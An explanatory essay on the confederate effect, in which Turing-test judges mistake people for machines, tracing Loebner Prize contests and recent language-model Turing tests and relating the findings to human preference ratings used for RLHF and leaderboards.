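# When human judges mistake people for machines, and what that says about AI evaluations that rely on human ratings

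## What are Turing-test judges and raters of AI answers asked to decide?

The Turing test, proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, tests whether a machine can converse so much like a person that people cannot tell the two apart. A judge exchanges typed messages with hidden partners, called witnesses, and then decides who is human. Most interest in the test has been in the machines, but judges can also mistake a person for a machine. Researchers call this the confederate effect because the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, called its human witnesses confederates.

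The mistake matters outside the test because AI developers also rely on people to judge text. They pay or invite people to read answers from AI models and say which is better. Those choices are used to rank models on public leaderboards and to help train new ones. Usually nobody knows which choice was right, whereas judgments in a Turing test can be marked right or wrong, so the test can measure how well people judge this kind of text. How far the results apply to rating AI answers depends on how similar the two tasks are.

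### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a game for a man, a woman and an interrogator, who sits in a separate room. The interrogator knows the other two only as X and Y, questions them, and then must decide which is the man and which is the woman. They type their answers so that the interrogator can't identify them by voice. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. This doesn't help her much, because if she types that she is the woman and that the interrogator should ignore the other player, the man can type the same thing.

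Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before. The measure was therefore the judge's error rate from the start. Turing imagined using several interrogators and compiling statistics on how often they identified the players correctly. He also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes of questioning.

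Readers of Turing still disagree about what counts as passing. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, points out that Turing never fixed the game's length or number of rounds. Some accounts take the 70 per cent in his prediction as the pass mark. Others say the machine passes if it does better than chance at convincing the judge that it is the human, and still others use as the standard how often judges go wrong in the original game with the man and the woman. Turing seems to have chosen an "average" interrogator deliberately. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, argues that Turing thought experts were biased against the machine, because people who can explain and predict a thing's behaviour are little tempted to see intelligence in it.

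Two years later, in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC radio discussion, Turing replaced the lone interrogator with a jury. The jury had to judge many times, and the hidden player was only sometimes a man. In Proudfoot's summary, each juror questions a single hidden player. Turing worried that jurors who feared the embarrassment of being fooled might answer "machine" every time, "without proper consideration". No machine would fool such jurors, but they would misjudge every human.

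Three-party and two-party tests are both still in use. In a three-party test, the judge talks to one human and one machine and decides which is the human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge chooses the machine. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one witness, either a human or a machine, and says "human" or "machine". The witness's pass rate is the share of its conversations in which the judge says "human". Human witnesses have pass rates too, and the conversations in which the judge calls them machines are cases of the confederate effect.

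In the three-party test that Jones and Bergen (2025) ran in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, the judge chatted with two witnesses, one human and one machine, on a split screen that looked like an ordinary messaging application. The judge sent the first message to both. After at most five minutes, the judge said which witness was human, how confident they were, and why. Jones and Bergen give two reasons to think this test is harder for the machine than the two-party test, in which the judge talks to only one witness. The judge can compare the machine with a real person instead of a mental picture of how people talk. The judge also knows that exactly one of the witnesses is human, whereas a two-party judge can go wrong simply by calling everybody human or everybody a machine.

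### Two ways to be wrong

A two-party verdict has four possible outcomes, and two of them are errors.

| | Judge says "human" | Judge says "machine" |
|---|---|---|
| **Witness is a person** | Correct | Error: human called machine (the confederate effect) |
| **Witness is a machine** | Error: machine called human | Correct |

Most of the public argument about the Turing test concerns the bottom left cell, where judges take a machine for a human. This can happen because of the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a simple program with human qualities, named after a rule-based chatbot of the 1960s. It can also happen because the machine imitates people well. *Human misidentification in Turing tests* examines the top right cell, using transcripts in which judges took hidden people for machines.

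A judge can make fewer errors of one kind by making more of the other. If a judge meets ten people and ten machines and, like Turing's nervous juror, answers "machine" every time, half of the answers are right, as they would be on average with a coin toss, but all ten errors are people mistaken for machines. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this, so readers need to see the two rows of the table separately.

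In a three-party test, a judge who picks the machine as the human also calls the human a machine, so every wrong verdict contains both errors. The verdict alone does not show whether the machine was unusually convincing or the person unusually unconvincing. The two-party test is therefore more informative for studying mistakes about people, although a lazy or suspicious judge can spoil it more easily.

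### The life of a preference label

A rater of AI answers has a different task. In an invented example, a user asks what a tenant can do when a landlord keeps the deposit because of scuff marks on a wall. Two models answer. The first answer takes three sentences and advises the tenant to ask for an itemised list of the damage and to reread the lease. The second is longer, has headings and a draft letter, and mentions a legal deadline by which the landlord must pay. The rater reads both and chooses the second. The record of the prompt, the two answers and the choice is called a preference label.

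A rater's choice between two answers may go to a human-preference leaderboard, which ranks models using many such choices. Arena, a public website, runs one. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains that the person who typed the prompt is also the rater, who sees answers from two anonymous models, votes for one, and only then learns which models they were. Arena's *FAQ* says that votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the ranking, a rule meant to keep the models' reputations from influencing it. A statistical model then turns the wins and losses into ratings, much as chess federations rate players. Arena's *How It Works* says the company also shares some of this feedback with model developers.

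Developers may also use the label to train an AI model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the work into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score predicting how much people will like it. Training pushes the score of the answer a rater chose above that of the one the rater rejected. Finally, the language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

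In the deposit example, the label would push the reward model slightly towards favouring long answers with headings and draft letters, confident statements about deadlines, or something else that the second answer had and the first lacked. The label does not record which of these led the rater to choose the second answer, and narrowing it down requires many labels.

The reward model is needed because people cannot read and score everything that a model writes in training. It learns from raters' comparisons and applies their judgments, right or wrong, to answers they never saw. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes collecting these comparisons as a critical bottleneck.

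RLHF was the technique behind the success of ChatGPT, and it is now one part of a larger process. Lambert also describes a newer kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for tasks where an automatic check can settle whether an answer is right. Preference training deals largely with style and with tastes that are hard to quantify. As a result, preference labels are mostly used for questions that have no answer key.

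### When two raters agree

Without an answer key, the usual way to examine labels is to give the same pair of answers to two raters and see whether they choose alike. The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is percentage agreement, the share of items on which both make the same choice. It can flatter the raters, because two people who choose without reading will also coincide some of the time. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

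κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than chance would produce.

Suppose that two raters each judge the same 100 pairs, and that in every pair one answer is longer than the other.

| | Rater 2 chooses the longer | Rater 2 chooses the shorter |
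|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1 chooses the longer** | 68 | 12 |
| **Rater 1 chooses the shorter** | 12 | 8 |

They agree on 68 + 8 = 76 of the 100 pairs, so percentage agreement is 76 per cent. Each rater chooses the longer answer 80 times in 100. Two people with that habit and no other connection would both choose the longer answer in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of pairs and both choose the shorter in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent, so they would agree on 68 per cent by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25.

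Kappa depends on how the analyst categorises the votes, so it means little without knowing the categories. If the website had shown the longer answer on the left in half of the pairs and an analyst had recorded the same votes as "left" and "right", each rater would have chosen each side about half of the time. Chance agreement would then be about 50 per cent and kappa about 0.52.

Neither measure shows whether the raters are right. Two judges who both mistake the same person for a machine agree perfectly. Measuring agreement is a good way to expose random errors, which differ from one person to the next and tend to average out over many votes. *Chatbot Arena*, which describes the design of Arena's ranking, refers to this kind of error when it mentions "the noisy nature of human preferences". Shared errors are harder to catch because they push people toward the same answer, which raises agreement,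 and extra votes do not remove them.

### With and without an answer key

A Turing-test verdict can be checked against the truth. Jones and Bergen could compare each verdict, and the confidence and reason the judge gave for it, with the actual identities of both witnesses. A preference label usually can't be checked this way. In the documentation for a tool that collects paired votes, NVIDIA recommends such votes for subjective matters, where "there is no ground truth to score against", and an ordinary metric where a ground truth exists.

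Some labels can be partly checked. If the deadline in the second answer about the deposit is false, a lawyer could establish that, and most people would then say that the rater had made a mistake, or at least had chosen without knowing something important. The label would be the same whether the deadline was true or false. It is less clear what would count as a mistake in judging which draft letter has the better tone.

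On one view, a label is wrong when it fails to record a real preference. In *Position*, a critique of how developers interpret such data, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write that standard RLHF assumes that each rater has a preference about the answers, that the task captures it, and that pooling the raters recovers the true signal where they disagree. They grant that these assumptions may be a fair approximation for many tasks, particularly where one answer is plainly better, but find them less reliable where raters form a view on the spot, or where one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. A rater can therefore misjudge the facts, or a label can misrepresent the rater's preference, and the data set has no column for checking either.

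Another difference is that a witness in a Turing test may be trying to deceive the judge. Turing said on the radio that the machine was "permitted all sorts of tricks", according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. A judge who knows this has reason to be suspicious of every witness, including the people. A rater who compares two answers about a deposit has no comparable reason to suspect a trick. The judge also decides about identity, while the rater decides about quality, and these can take different skills. A person who is hopeless at spotting machines might still know a good letter from a bad one.

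On a leaderboard, both answers normally come from AI models, so raters cannot mistake a person for a machine. When evaluators include a human baseline, meaning work by people that is rated alongside the models' work, a rater may form a belief about who wrote what, and that belief may be wrong.

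## How did contest judges come to take people for machines?

The confederate effect first attracted notice at the first Loebner Prize, a contest for computer programs held in Boston on 8 November 1991, when judges mistook a woman who knew a great deal about Shakespeare for a computer. Hugh Loebner had founded the competition, and the psychologist Robert Epstein organised the event. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes it. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, was a referee in the room where the human witnesses sat, and thought the contest misconceived.

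### Two people left in the game

The organisers planned to have ten witnesses, six of them programs and four of them human confederates. They recruited the judges and confederates through a newspaper job advertisement, choosing people with no special knowledge of computer science. The prize committee saw no chance of a program surviving an unrestricted conversation, so each witness had one announced topic, and the judges had to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile". On the day, three rented computers failed to connect to the judges' terminals. After almost two hours the committee gave up and started with two confederates instead of four. It also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven because the press had deadlines.

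Of the two remaining confederates, Cynthia Clay had chosen Shakespeare as her topic and Lisette Gozo had chosen women's clothing. The programs' topics included dry martinis, Burgundy wines and "whimsical conversation". Each judge ranked all eight witnesses from least to most human-like, then drew a line between those they took for programs and those they took for people. The ranking decided the prize. The committee collected the lines only for information, but they show which witnesses each judge misidentified.

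On average, the judges ranked both people above all six programs. But three of the ten judges classified Clay as a machine, at least one of them because they thought no human would know that much about Shakespeare. By Shieber's figures, the judges were wrong in 3 of their 20 verdicts on people (15 per cent) and 8 of their 60 verdicts on programs (13 per cent). Newspaper coverage focused more on the programs, especially on the five judges who mistook the winner, Joseph Weintraub's whimsical program, for a person. One headline read "Computer fools half of human panel".

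The 15 per cent is an average that hides a large difference between Clay and Gozo. All three errors were about Clay, whom nearly a third of the judges took for a machine. Shieber records none for Gozo, although one judge ranked two programs above her. Epstein gave a lower count in a 1992 message that Shieber quotes, writing that two judges had mistaken a confederate for a computer. Shieber does not explain the difference. If each of those two judges made one such mistake, the rate falls to 10 per cent.

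The missing confederates also distorted the verdicts. The judges knew that at least two witnesses were people and at least two were programs, but only two people took part. A judge who took Clay for a machine therefore had to classify at least one program as human. Mistaking a program for a person did not force a second error, since a judge could classify Clay, Gozo and the whimsical program as human and be wrong only once.

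Shieber thought the rule might account for one or two of the errors. Epstein replied that it could have forced a judge to call a program human in only two cases, which Shieber took as confirmation. Epstein added that two judges had ignored the rule and drawn the line after a single entry. If that means they put only one witness on the human side, they must have mistaken at least one of the two confederates for a machine.

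The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who headed the prize committee, hoped the contest would teach people something about social psychology, if not much about AI. Shieber objected that nobody had designed or run it as a controlled experiment. In Clay's case, nobody else talked about Shakespeare and Clay was supposed to talk about nothing else, so the results can't show whether the judges would have suspected a different Shakespeare enthusiast, or Clay talking about gardening. The judges' expectations may also have mattered. More than one had tried ELIZA at the job interview and arrived expecting a lot of computers. A judge with that expectation could easily mistake a well-informed person for a good program.

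### Ninety-nine second opinions

The term "confederate effect" dates from 2005, when Shah and Henry's *The Confederate Effect in Human-Machine Textual Interaction* applied it to conversations from the 2003 Loebner Prize. By then the organisers had stopped restricting topics, but each judge still questioned one hidden witness at a time, as Huma Shah recalls in *The Turing test is more than mere theatre* (Cambridge Blog, 2016).

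Nine judges each spent five minutes with two human confederates and eight programs. They scored each one on a scale where 1 meant "definitely a machine", 2 "probably a machine" and 4 "probably a human". Both confederates scored higher than the best program, but their averages of 3.867 and 3.667 fell just short of "probably a human".

Most of the judges recognised the lower-scoring confederate as a person and two were badly wrong, but those averages make the judges look unsure as a group. Judge 2 gave him a 2, and Judge 4 gave him a 1. If all nine scores counted equally, the other seven judges must have averaged about 4.3.

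One way to tell whether those judges were careless is to see whether other people make the same mistake. Shah and Henry gave transcripts to 99 readers, 46 children aged 8 to 12 and 53 first-year undergraduates. Each reader had twenty minutes to read one transcript and mark each of its two speakers as human or machine on a form. The readers therefore classified the judge as well as the other speaker, without knowing which was which.

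| Conversation | Readers | Called the witness a machine | Called the judge a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 2 with Confederate 1 | 31 | 19 (61%) | 14 (45%) |
| Judge 4 with Confederate 1 | 25 | 4 (16%) | 19 (76%) |
| Judge 7 with Confederate 2 | 19 | 10 (53%) | 11 (58%) |
| Judge 4 with Jabberwock, a program | 24 | 21 (88%) | 5 at most (21%) |

Shah and Henry chose these four conversations because a contest judge had misjudged each one, so the percentages don't estimate how often people mistake a person for a machine. In three of them, the judge had scored the human confederate as "probably" or "definitely" a machine. In the fourth, Judge 4 had scored Jabberwock as "probably a human". The study can show whether a given mistake was one judge's lapse or whether the conversation tended to mislead other readers too.

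Most readers of Judge 2's conversation repeated the judge's error, as did about half of those who read Judge 7's. Judge 4's verdict on Confederate 1 looks like a personal lapse, because only 4 of 25 readers agreed with it and one more was undecided. A majority vote among readers would have corrected Judge 4's verdict but confirmed Judge 2's mistake.

The most striking figure in the table is the 76 per cent of readers who took Judge 4 for a machine. The transcript helps explain why. The confederate chats, teases and at one point asks whether Judge 4 is a computer, while Judge 4 gives answers such as "By car" and "Too far". Yet when Judge 4 talked to Jabberwock, at least 19 of 24 readers recognised the judge as human. The readers and the conversation were different, but how human Judge 4 appeared seems to have depended a good deal on the conversation partner.

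Another, simpler cause may be that many readers assumed each conversation contained exactly one machine and looked for it, although three of the four contained none. That would explain why each transcript received roughly one "machine" verdict per reader: 33 from 31 readers, 23 from 25, 21 from 19, and between 21 and 26 from 24. Shah and Henry do not analyse the answers in this way. The researcher had also opened each session with a discussion of the film *I, Robot*, which may have encouraged readers to look for a machine.

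### Pairs without a machine

A judge who expects one machine is a problem for any three-party test. Shah and Warwick's *Distinguishing AI from Male/Female Dialogue* quotes Turing's 1952 remedy for jurors who might answer "machine" every time, which was to ensure that "sometimes they really are dealing with a man and not a machine".

When Shah and Kevin Warwick ran the 2008 Loebner Prize at the University of Reading, they adapted Turing's remedy to tests with two witnesses. Twenty-four judges questioned pairs of witnesses on a split screen in 96 five-minute tests. Most pairs consisted of a person and a program, but some, unknown to the judges, consisted of two people or two programs. Warwick and Shah (2016), in *The 2008 Reading University Turing Tests*, say they included the pairs of people so that judges would pay attention to what the witnesses typed and not automatically label one a human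 and the other a machine.

In twenty-four of the tests, the judge questioned two people and no machine. These tests show the confederate effect most clearly, since no program could make a person seem less human by comparison, but they are biased because a judge who assumes that one of the two is a machine will call somebody a machine however human both appear. One judge, J1, asked a woman and a man whether they liked science fiction, and both were evasive. The man, an international student, kept asking J1 the questions in return. J1 decided that the woman was a man and that the man was a machine, gave the man 60 out of 100 for conversation, and explained that he had "missed some questions". Nobody can know whether J1 would have said the same after being told that both might be human.

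In 12 of these 24 pairs, Shah and Warwick counted a different mistake, in which the judge recognised a person as human but got that person's sex wrong.

The 2008 contest also led to a dispute over the judges. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues served as judges and then published an evaluation of the contest, *Turing's Imitation Game: Still an Impossible Challenge for All Machines and Some Judges* (Floridi, Taddeo and Turilli, 2009). The organisers replied that the critics were themselves among the judges who had struggled. According to *Hidden interlocutor misidentification in practical Turing Tests* (Shah and Warwick, 2010), Floridi's team took part in nine of the 96 tests, several times mistook a machine for a human or a human for a machine, and identified fewer than 56 per cent correctly, which would fit five right out of nine. The organisers' more serious objection was that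 the team had written its evaluation on the assumption that those wrong verdicts were right.

The organisers were defending their own event, and nine tests are too few to rank anybody as a judge. Their reply also doesn't show that the programs did well. *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game* (Shah and Warwick, 2010) reports that none of them reached 30 per cent in the paired tests. These judges could still go wrong even if the programs were poor. The reply's most useful detail is that informed people misjudged witnesses without noticing, and could learn of their errors only because the organisers held the answer key.

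### Bletchley Park and the Royal Society

On 23 June 2012, the centenary of Turing's birth, the same organisers staged 180 tests at Bletchley Park. Half were controls. Shah, Warwick and colleagues report the other half in *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*: 30 two-party tests of a program and 60 tests that paired a program with a person. In eight of the 60, the judge took the program for a human. In four of those eight, the judge called both the program and the person human. In the other four, the judge called the program human and the person a machine.

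One judge mistook the person for the program and the program for the person. The person had answered politely about films, driving and trains, and had called the film *Avengers Assemble* "just a bit of fun". The program had written that it owned a guinea pig that squealed Beethoven every morning, which infuriated the neighbours.

Four people out of 60 is a minimum, because Shah and colleagues were counting failures to spot the program. Their eight failures don't include any judge who correctly identified the program but also called the person a machine. The control tests would be more informative, because they produced 90 verdicts on human beings, 30 from two-party tests with one person and 60 from 30 tests with pairs of people. But the paper is about how the programs performed and leaves those verdicts out.

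Warwick was one of the hidden humans that day. Six judges questioned him and none called him human, as Warwick and Shah recall in *The Future of Human-Machine Communications*. One judge said at the start, "I'm good", and Warwick asked whether that was a name, "like in the Good Life", a British television comedy about a couple named Tom and Barbara Good. The judge apparently didn't know the show, asked whether those were Warwick's names, and at the end marked him as definitely a machine.

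Six failures in a row are unlikely to be bad luck. If each judge had a one in four chance of failing to recognise a given person as human, which is higher than the error rates the contests suggest, six independent judges would all fail with the same witness about once in 4,000 times. Warwick's way of talking, or what these judges expected, probably misled all of them. As an organiser of the tests, he was hardly an average witness, but Clay's three errors and Gozo's none also suggest that mistakes about people cluster around particular people. *Some Implications of a Sample of Practical Turing Tests* (Warwick, Shah and Moor, 2013) presents six surprising conversations from Bletchley Park and stresses how subjective it is to attribute intelligence to another mind, but subjective judgments can still agree with one another, as those of Warwick's six judges did.

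Two years later, on 6 and 7 June 2014, Warwick and Shah ran 150 paired tests at the Royal Society in London. Each of the 30 judges met five programs, each paired with a different person. This time the judges knew that every pair contained one human and one machine, though they could still mark either one as human, machine or "unsure". The event made news because of Eugene Goostman, a chatbot with the persona of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Ten of the 30 judges failed to identify it as a machine, and Warwick and Shah (2015) declared in *Can machines think?* that it had passed the Turing test.

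Their paper sets aside mistakes about people, but it describes enough of the verdicts for a reader to count them. Judges decided that five of the 30 people paired with the chatbot Eugene Goostman were machines, and were unsure about two others. They judged the chatbot to be human six times and were unsure four times. These tests made the chatbot famous for passing as a person, but judges mistook people for machines almost as often as they mistook it for a person.

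Two judges called both witnesses machines and four called both human, although all of them had confirmed they understood there was one of each. Warwick and Shah count 13 failures in 30 tests, up from 10, when they include every test in which the judge did not identify both witnesses correctly.

### How many people, out of how many?

This rough tally, based on the published figures, lists "unsure" verdicts separately from errors. "At least" means that a count covers only some of the errors.

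| Contest | People called machines | Programs called human |
|---|---|---|
| 1991, Shieber's count | 3 of 20 | 8 of 60 |
| 2003 | at least 3 of 18 | at least 1 of 72 |
| 2012, person paired with program | at least 4 of 60 | 8 of 60 |
| 2014, pairs with Eugene Goostman | 5 of 30, and 2 unsure | 6 of 30, and 4 unsure |

It would be wrong to add up the columns or read a trend into the rows, because the judges worked under different rules each time and the 2014 row covers only a fifth of that year's tests. The samples are also tiny. Even if the 20 verdicts on people in 1991 had been independent, 3 errors would be compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 5 to 36 per cent. They were not independent, because all 20 concerned the same two women. The 1991 sample is in practice two people, and its error rate depends a good deal on who they were.

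The contests also differed from the game Turing described, in which the human player tries to help the interrogator. At Bletchley Park and the Royal Society, the organisers asked the human witnesses to be themselves, and in 2014 they offered no payment or other incentive. One witness at Bletchley Park told a judge, "I do not have a name", and denied ever having been to Bletchley Park. Warwick and Shah find that judge's verdict of "machine" defensible, and it is hard to disagree. Some judges who learned of their errors asked whether the humans had been told to act like machines, and Shah writes on the Cambridge Blog that they had not. But people with no reason to seem human may not try hard to do so, so the error rate in such a test depends on the witnesses' effort as well as the judges' skill.

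Published accounts sometimes disagree even about a contest's basic conditions. *Can machines think?* reports that the 2014 judges looked at both complete transcripts before deciding. Warwick and Shah (2016), in *The importance of a human viewpoint on computer natural language capabilities*, write that in the same tests the screen cut off at the end and the judges had to rely on first impressions. Because of this conflict, the event can't show whether rereading protects people from being taken for machines.

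Judges began mistaking people for machines before machines were nearly indistinguishable from people, so progress in machines doesn't explain how the mistake began. In 1991, computer experts could readily tell the programs from the human confederates, and the winning program repeated judges' sentences back to them with the pronouns swapped, sometimes wrongly. Clay's judges talked with programs of this standard, and three of them still took her for a machine.

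## How often are people taken for machines now that the machines are language models?

In written tests from the past few years, judges who gave a separate verdict on each person mistook about a quarter to a third of them for machines, compared with about one in six in the more complete counts from older contests. Judges who had to choose which of two participants was a person and which was a language model did well against early models, but they were wrong about half the time or more against recent models given good instructions for acting human. Unlike separate verdicts, these choices depend on how good the machine is as well as on the person and the judge.

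### Verdicts on one person at a time

The largest test was *Human or Not?*, an online game that Jannai and colleagues launched in 2023. More than 1.5 million people held over 10 million conversations in its first month, according to *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026). Each player chatted with an anonymous partner for two minutes, then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. The designers gave the bots backstories, slang and deliberate flaws, and had some of them leave mid-game.

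Players guessed correctly in 68 per cent of all games and in 60 per cent of games against bots. If half of their partners were people, they guessed correctly in 76 per cent of games with people. If 60 per cent were people, that figure falls to about 73 per cent. Under either assumption, players mistook roughly one person in four for a bot.

The game allowed only short messages, sent in strict turns under a time limit. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) criticises tests with a single chat and rigid turns because they hide a machine's weaknesses, and calls them a very simple version of Turing's test, "one in which humans do not perform well". The format probably also makes people harder to recognise as human, since they can show little of themselves in a few hurried lines.

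For the controlled experiment in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies, and divided them at random into five groups. One group served as witnesses and tried to persuade the judges that they were human. Everyone else was a judge and questioned one witness, which was a person, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA. Each participant had one conversation, limited to five minutes. Judges decided that the witness was human in 67 per cent of conversations with people, 54 per cent with GPT-4, 50 per cent with GPT-3.5 and 22 per cent with ELIZA.

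A third of the people therefore failed to convince a judge. One judge was completely certain that a real person was an AI, because the replies came slowly and the witness wouldn't name a specific place where they had grown up. If the groups were equal in size, about 100 judges met a person, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 43 per cent. The result seems unlikely to be a fluke, though, because *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) puts the human pass rate in Jones and Bergen's earlier work at 66 per cent, almost the same as here. The 2024 witnesses were also trying to pass, whereas the organisers at Bletchley Park and the Royal Society had asked theirs only to be themselves.

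Judges who only read a conversation make the mistake about as often. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022) collected written chats of 30 messages in which either side could be a person or a program, then asked other people to say which speakers were human. These judges took 34 per cent of the people for machines, even though the programs were older ones such as Blenderbot and a version of GPT-3. The rate was 36 per cent when two people had been talking to each other and 32 per cent when a person had been talking to a machine, so a machine's presence made little difference.

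In the Turing Hotel, Di Maio and colleagues' own experiment, 17 people and 19 AI agents met in group chats of four, talked for three minutes and then marked which of the others were human. The agents ran on fairly small open models and wrote messages more than three times as long as the people's. Going by the paper's text, the human participants still failed to recognise 34 per cent of the people. This rate is less certain than the others, because a caption in the same paper defines the recall figure behind it as the share of AI agents detected. Some of the errors may also be careless, since anyone a participant forgot to mark would count as a machine.

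Speech gives judges more evidence than text does. For *Human or Machine?* (2026), Li, Gao and colleagues built a website where 397 people listened to recorded dialogues and decided whether one of the speakers was human, giving 2,968 verdicts in total. Listeners took the nine speech systems for people only 7 to 31 per cent of the time. They took real people for machines in 13 per cent of verdicts on English dialogues and 30 per cent on Chinese ones.

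The recordings may have made people sound more mechanical than they are. Speech systems can't yet interrupt and talk over a partner as people do, so Li and colleagues discarded many human dialogues that contained interruptions. They also evened out the pauses and volume. These changes made the comparison fairer to the machines but removed some of the irregularities that might help a listener recognise a person. The listeners also couldn't ask questions, so their errors are more like those of Zhang and colleagues' readers than those of a judge in a live test.

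### Choosing between a person and a machine

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, published in PNAS in May 2026, Jones and Bergen analyse 1,023 games of their split-screen, three-party test. The participants were 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, and each played four rounds as a judge and four as a witness.

The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA. Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMa two kinds of instructions. In the plain version, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human, and they gave it background information, including recent news. In the persona version, they also told it to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang.

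With the persona, GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games and LLaMa won 56 per cent. Without it, GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent and LLaMa 38 per cent. ELIZA won 23 per cent, and GPT-4o, which had only the plain instructions, won 21 per cent.

A judge who picks the machine as the human also takes the person for the machine, so a machine's win rate is also the rate at which judges make that mistake about its human opponents. Judges took the person for the machine in 185 of the 254 games played by GPT-4.5 with the persona, and in 479 of the 1,023 games (47 per cent) across all the machines.

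That total depends on which machines the researchers chose. It would have been about 23 per cent if they had used only ELIZA and about 73 per cent if they had used only GPT-4.5 with the persona, even though the human witnesses came from the same pool. A judge who finds both witnesses fully convincing must still call one of them a machine, and will guess wrong half the time. A win rate of 50 per cent therefore doesn't mean that half of the people seemed like machines.

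The games against ELIZA come closest to testing how well people pass as human on their own, because ELIZA is such a weak competitor. Judges still picked ELIZA as the human in 31 of 133 games. Some explained that it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. A judge who reasons this way can pick ELIZA without recognising anything human in its answers, and so label the person a machine by elimination.

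Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked real people. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a machine can match their idea of a person better than many people do. The model was also told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, while the human witnesses were given no persona. Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study and picked the combinations that worked best. They suggest that people might have equalled the model if they had played the same character.

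Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with longer games, since five minutes may seem too short for a fair trial. This time, 205 people from Prolific played 396 games of exactly 15 minutes, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and LLaMa 56 per cent, while ELIZA won 17 per cent. Among the Prolific judges in the five-minute games, LLaMa had won 65 per cent and ELIZA 27 per cent, so the extra time may have helped the judges a little, but either drop could be due to chance. In the long games, judges did no better when the witnesses sent more messages.

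Judges found this choice much easier a few years earlier. Jones and Bergen cite three-party tests of older language models in which judges identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues ran a live test in which judges could ask a person and GPT-3.5 up to 20 questions, and the judges were right every time. In the same study, people who read transcripts mistook a third of the humans for machines. Unlike the readers, the live judges could choose their own questions and compare two witnesses, so the results don't conflict.

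Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected judges to regain their advantage in Finnish, because models learn from far less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. In May 2026, 36 people completed an online game in Finnish in which each questioned a person and ChatGPT 5.2 while also answering somebody else's questions. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

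The judges' final verdicts were 17 right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided, where "undecided" means the judge reported the lowest level of confidence. The judges also gave a verdict after every question, and those were 66 right, 70 wrong and 42 undecided. By the end they were much less often undecided but hardly more accurate. With so few games, the true error rate could be anywhere from about a third to almost two thirds. The result still counts against the idea that machines pass only in English.

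ChatGPT 5.2, the model in the Finnish study, also wrote its own instructions. Segersven and Henttonen gave it the description of the game that the human players received and asked it to write instructions for passing as a person. They used what it wrote, adding only that each answer should be about as long as the person's. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen had said that the PNAS models could appear human but seemed less able to work out what this required. ChatGPT 5.2 apparently could work it out, at least when its answers were kept to a human length.

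Language models can make people harder to identify even without instructions to imitate them. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed 3,824 people a short story about something like a lie or a misunderstanding, followed by two correct answers to a question about it, one from a person and one from a model given no such instructions. Each judge gave one verdict. The researchers report sensitivity, a measure of how well judges separate the two kinds of answer, rather than error rates. If judges did not favour the first or the second answer, the reported sensitivity implies that those asked to find the person's answer were wrong roughly 29 per cent of the time when the other came from GPT-4 and 45 per cent when it came from GPT-5.

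Judges may mistake even people they know for machines. In the Personal Imitation Game, Wellyanto and colleagues built a system that imitated one of the paper's authors, using ten years of the author's messages. The author's friends and colleagues chatted with the author and the system together and had to say which was the author. The game gives players a topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so that they can't identify the author by asking about last year's birthday present.

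The friends chose the machine in 7 of 20 rounds. In ten other rounds, the system competed with human friends who were also imitating the author, and judges chose the system seven times. Both results are consistent with chance. The table below leaves this game out because a judge who rejects the real author may think the author is an impostor but not a machine, which is a different kind of mistake.

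| Test | Machines | People taken for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate verdicts** | | |
| *Human or Not?*, two-minute chats | Bots with backstories | about 24–27%, inferred |
| Jones and Bergen, 2024, five-minute chats | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ELIZA | 33% |
| Zhang and colleagues, transcripts | Older programs | 34% |
| Di Maio and colleagues, group chats | Small open models | 34%, definition unclear |
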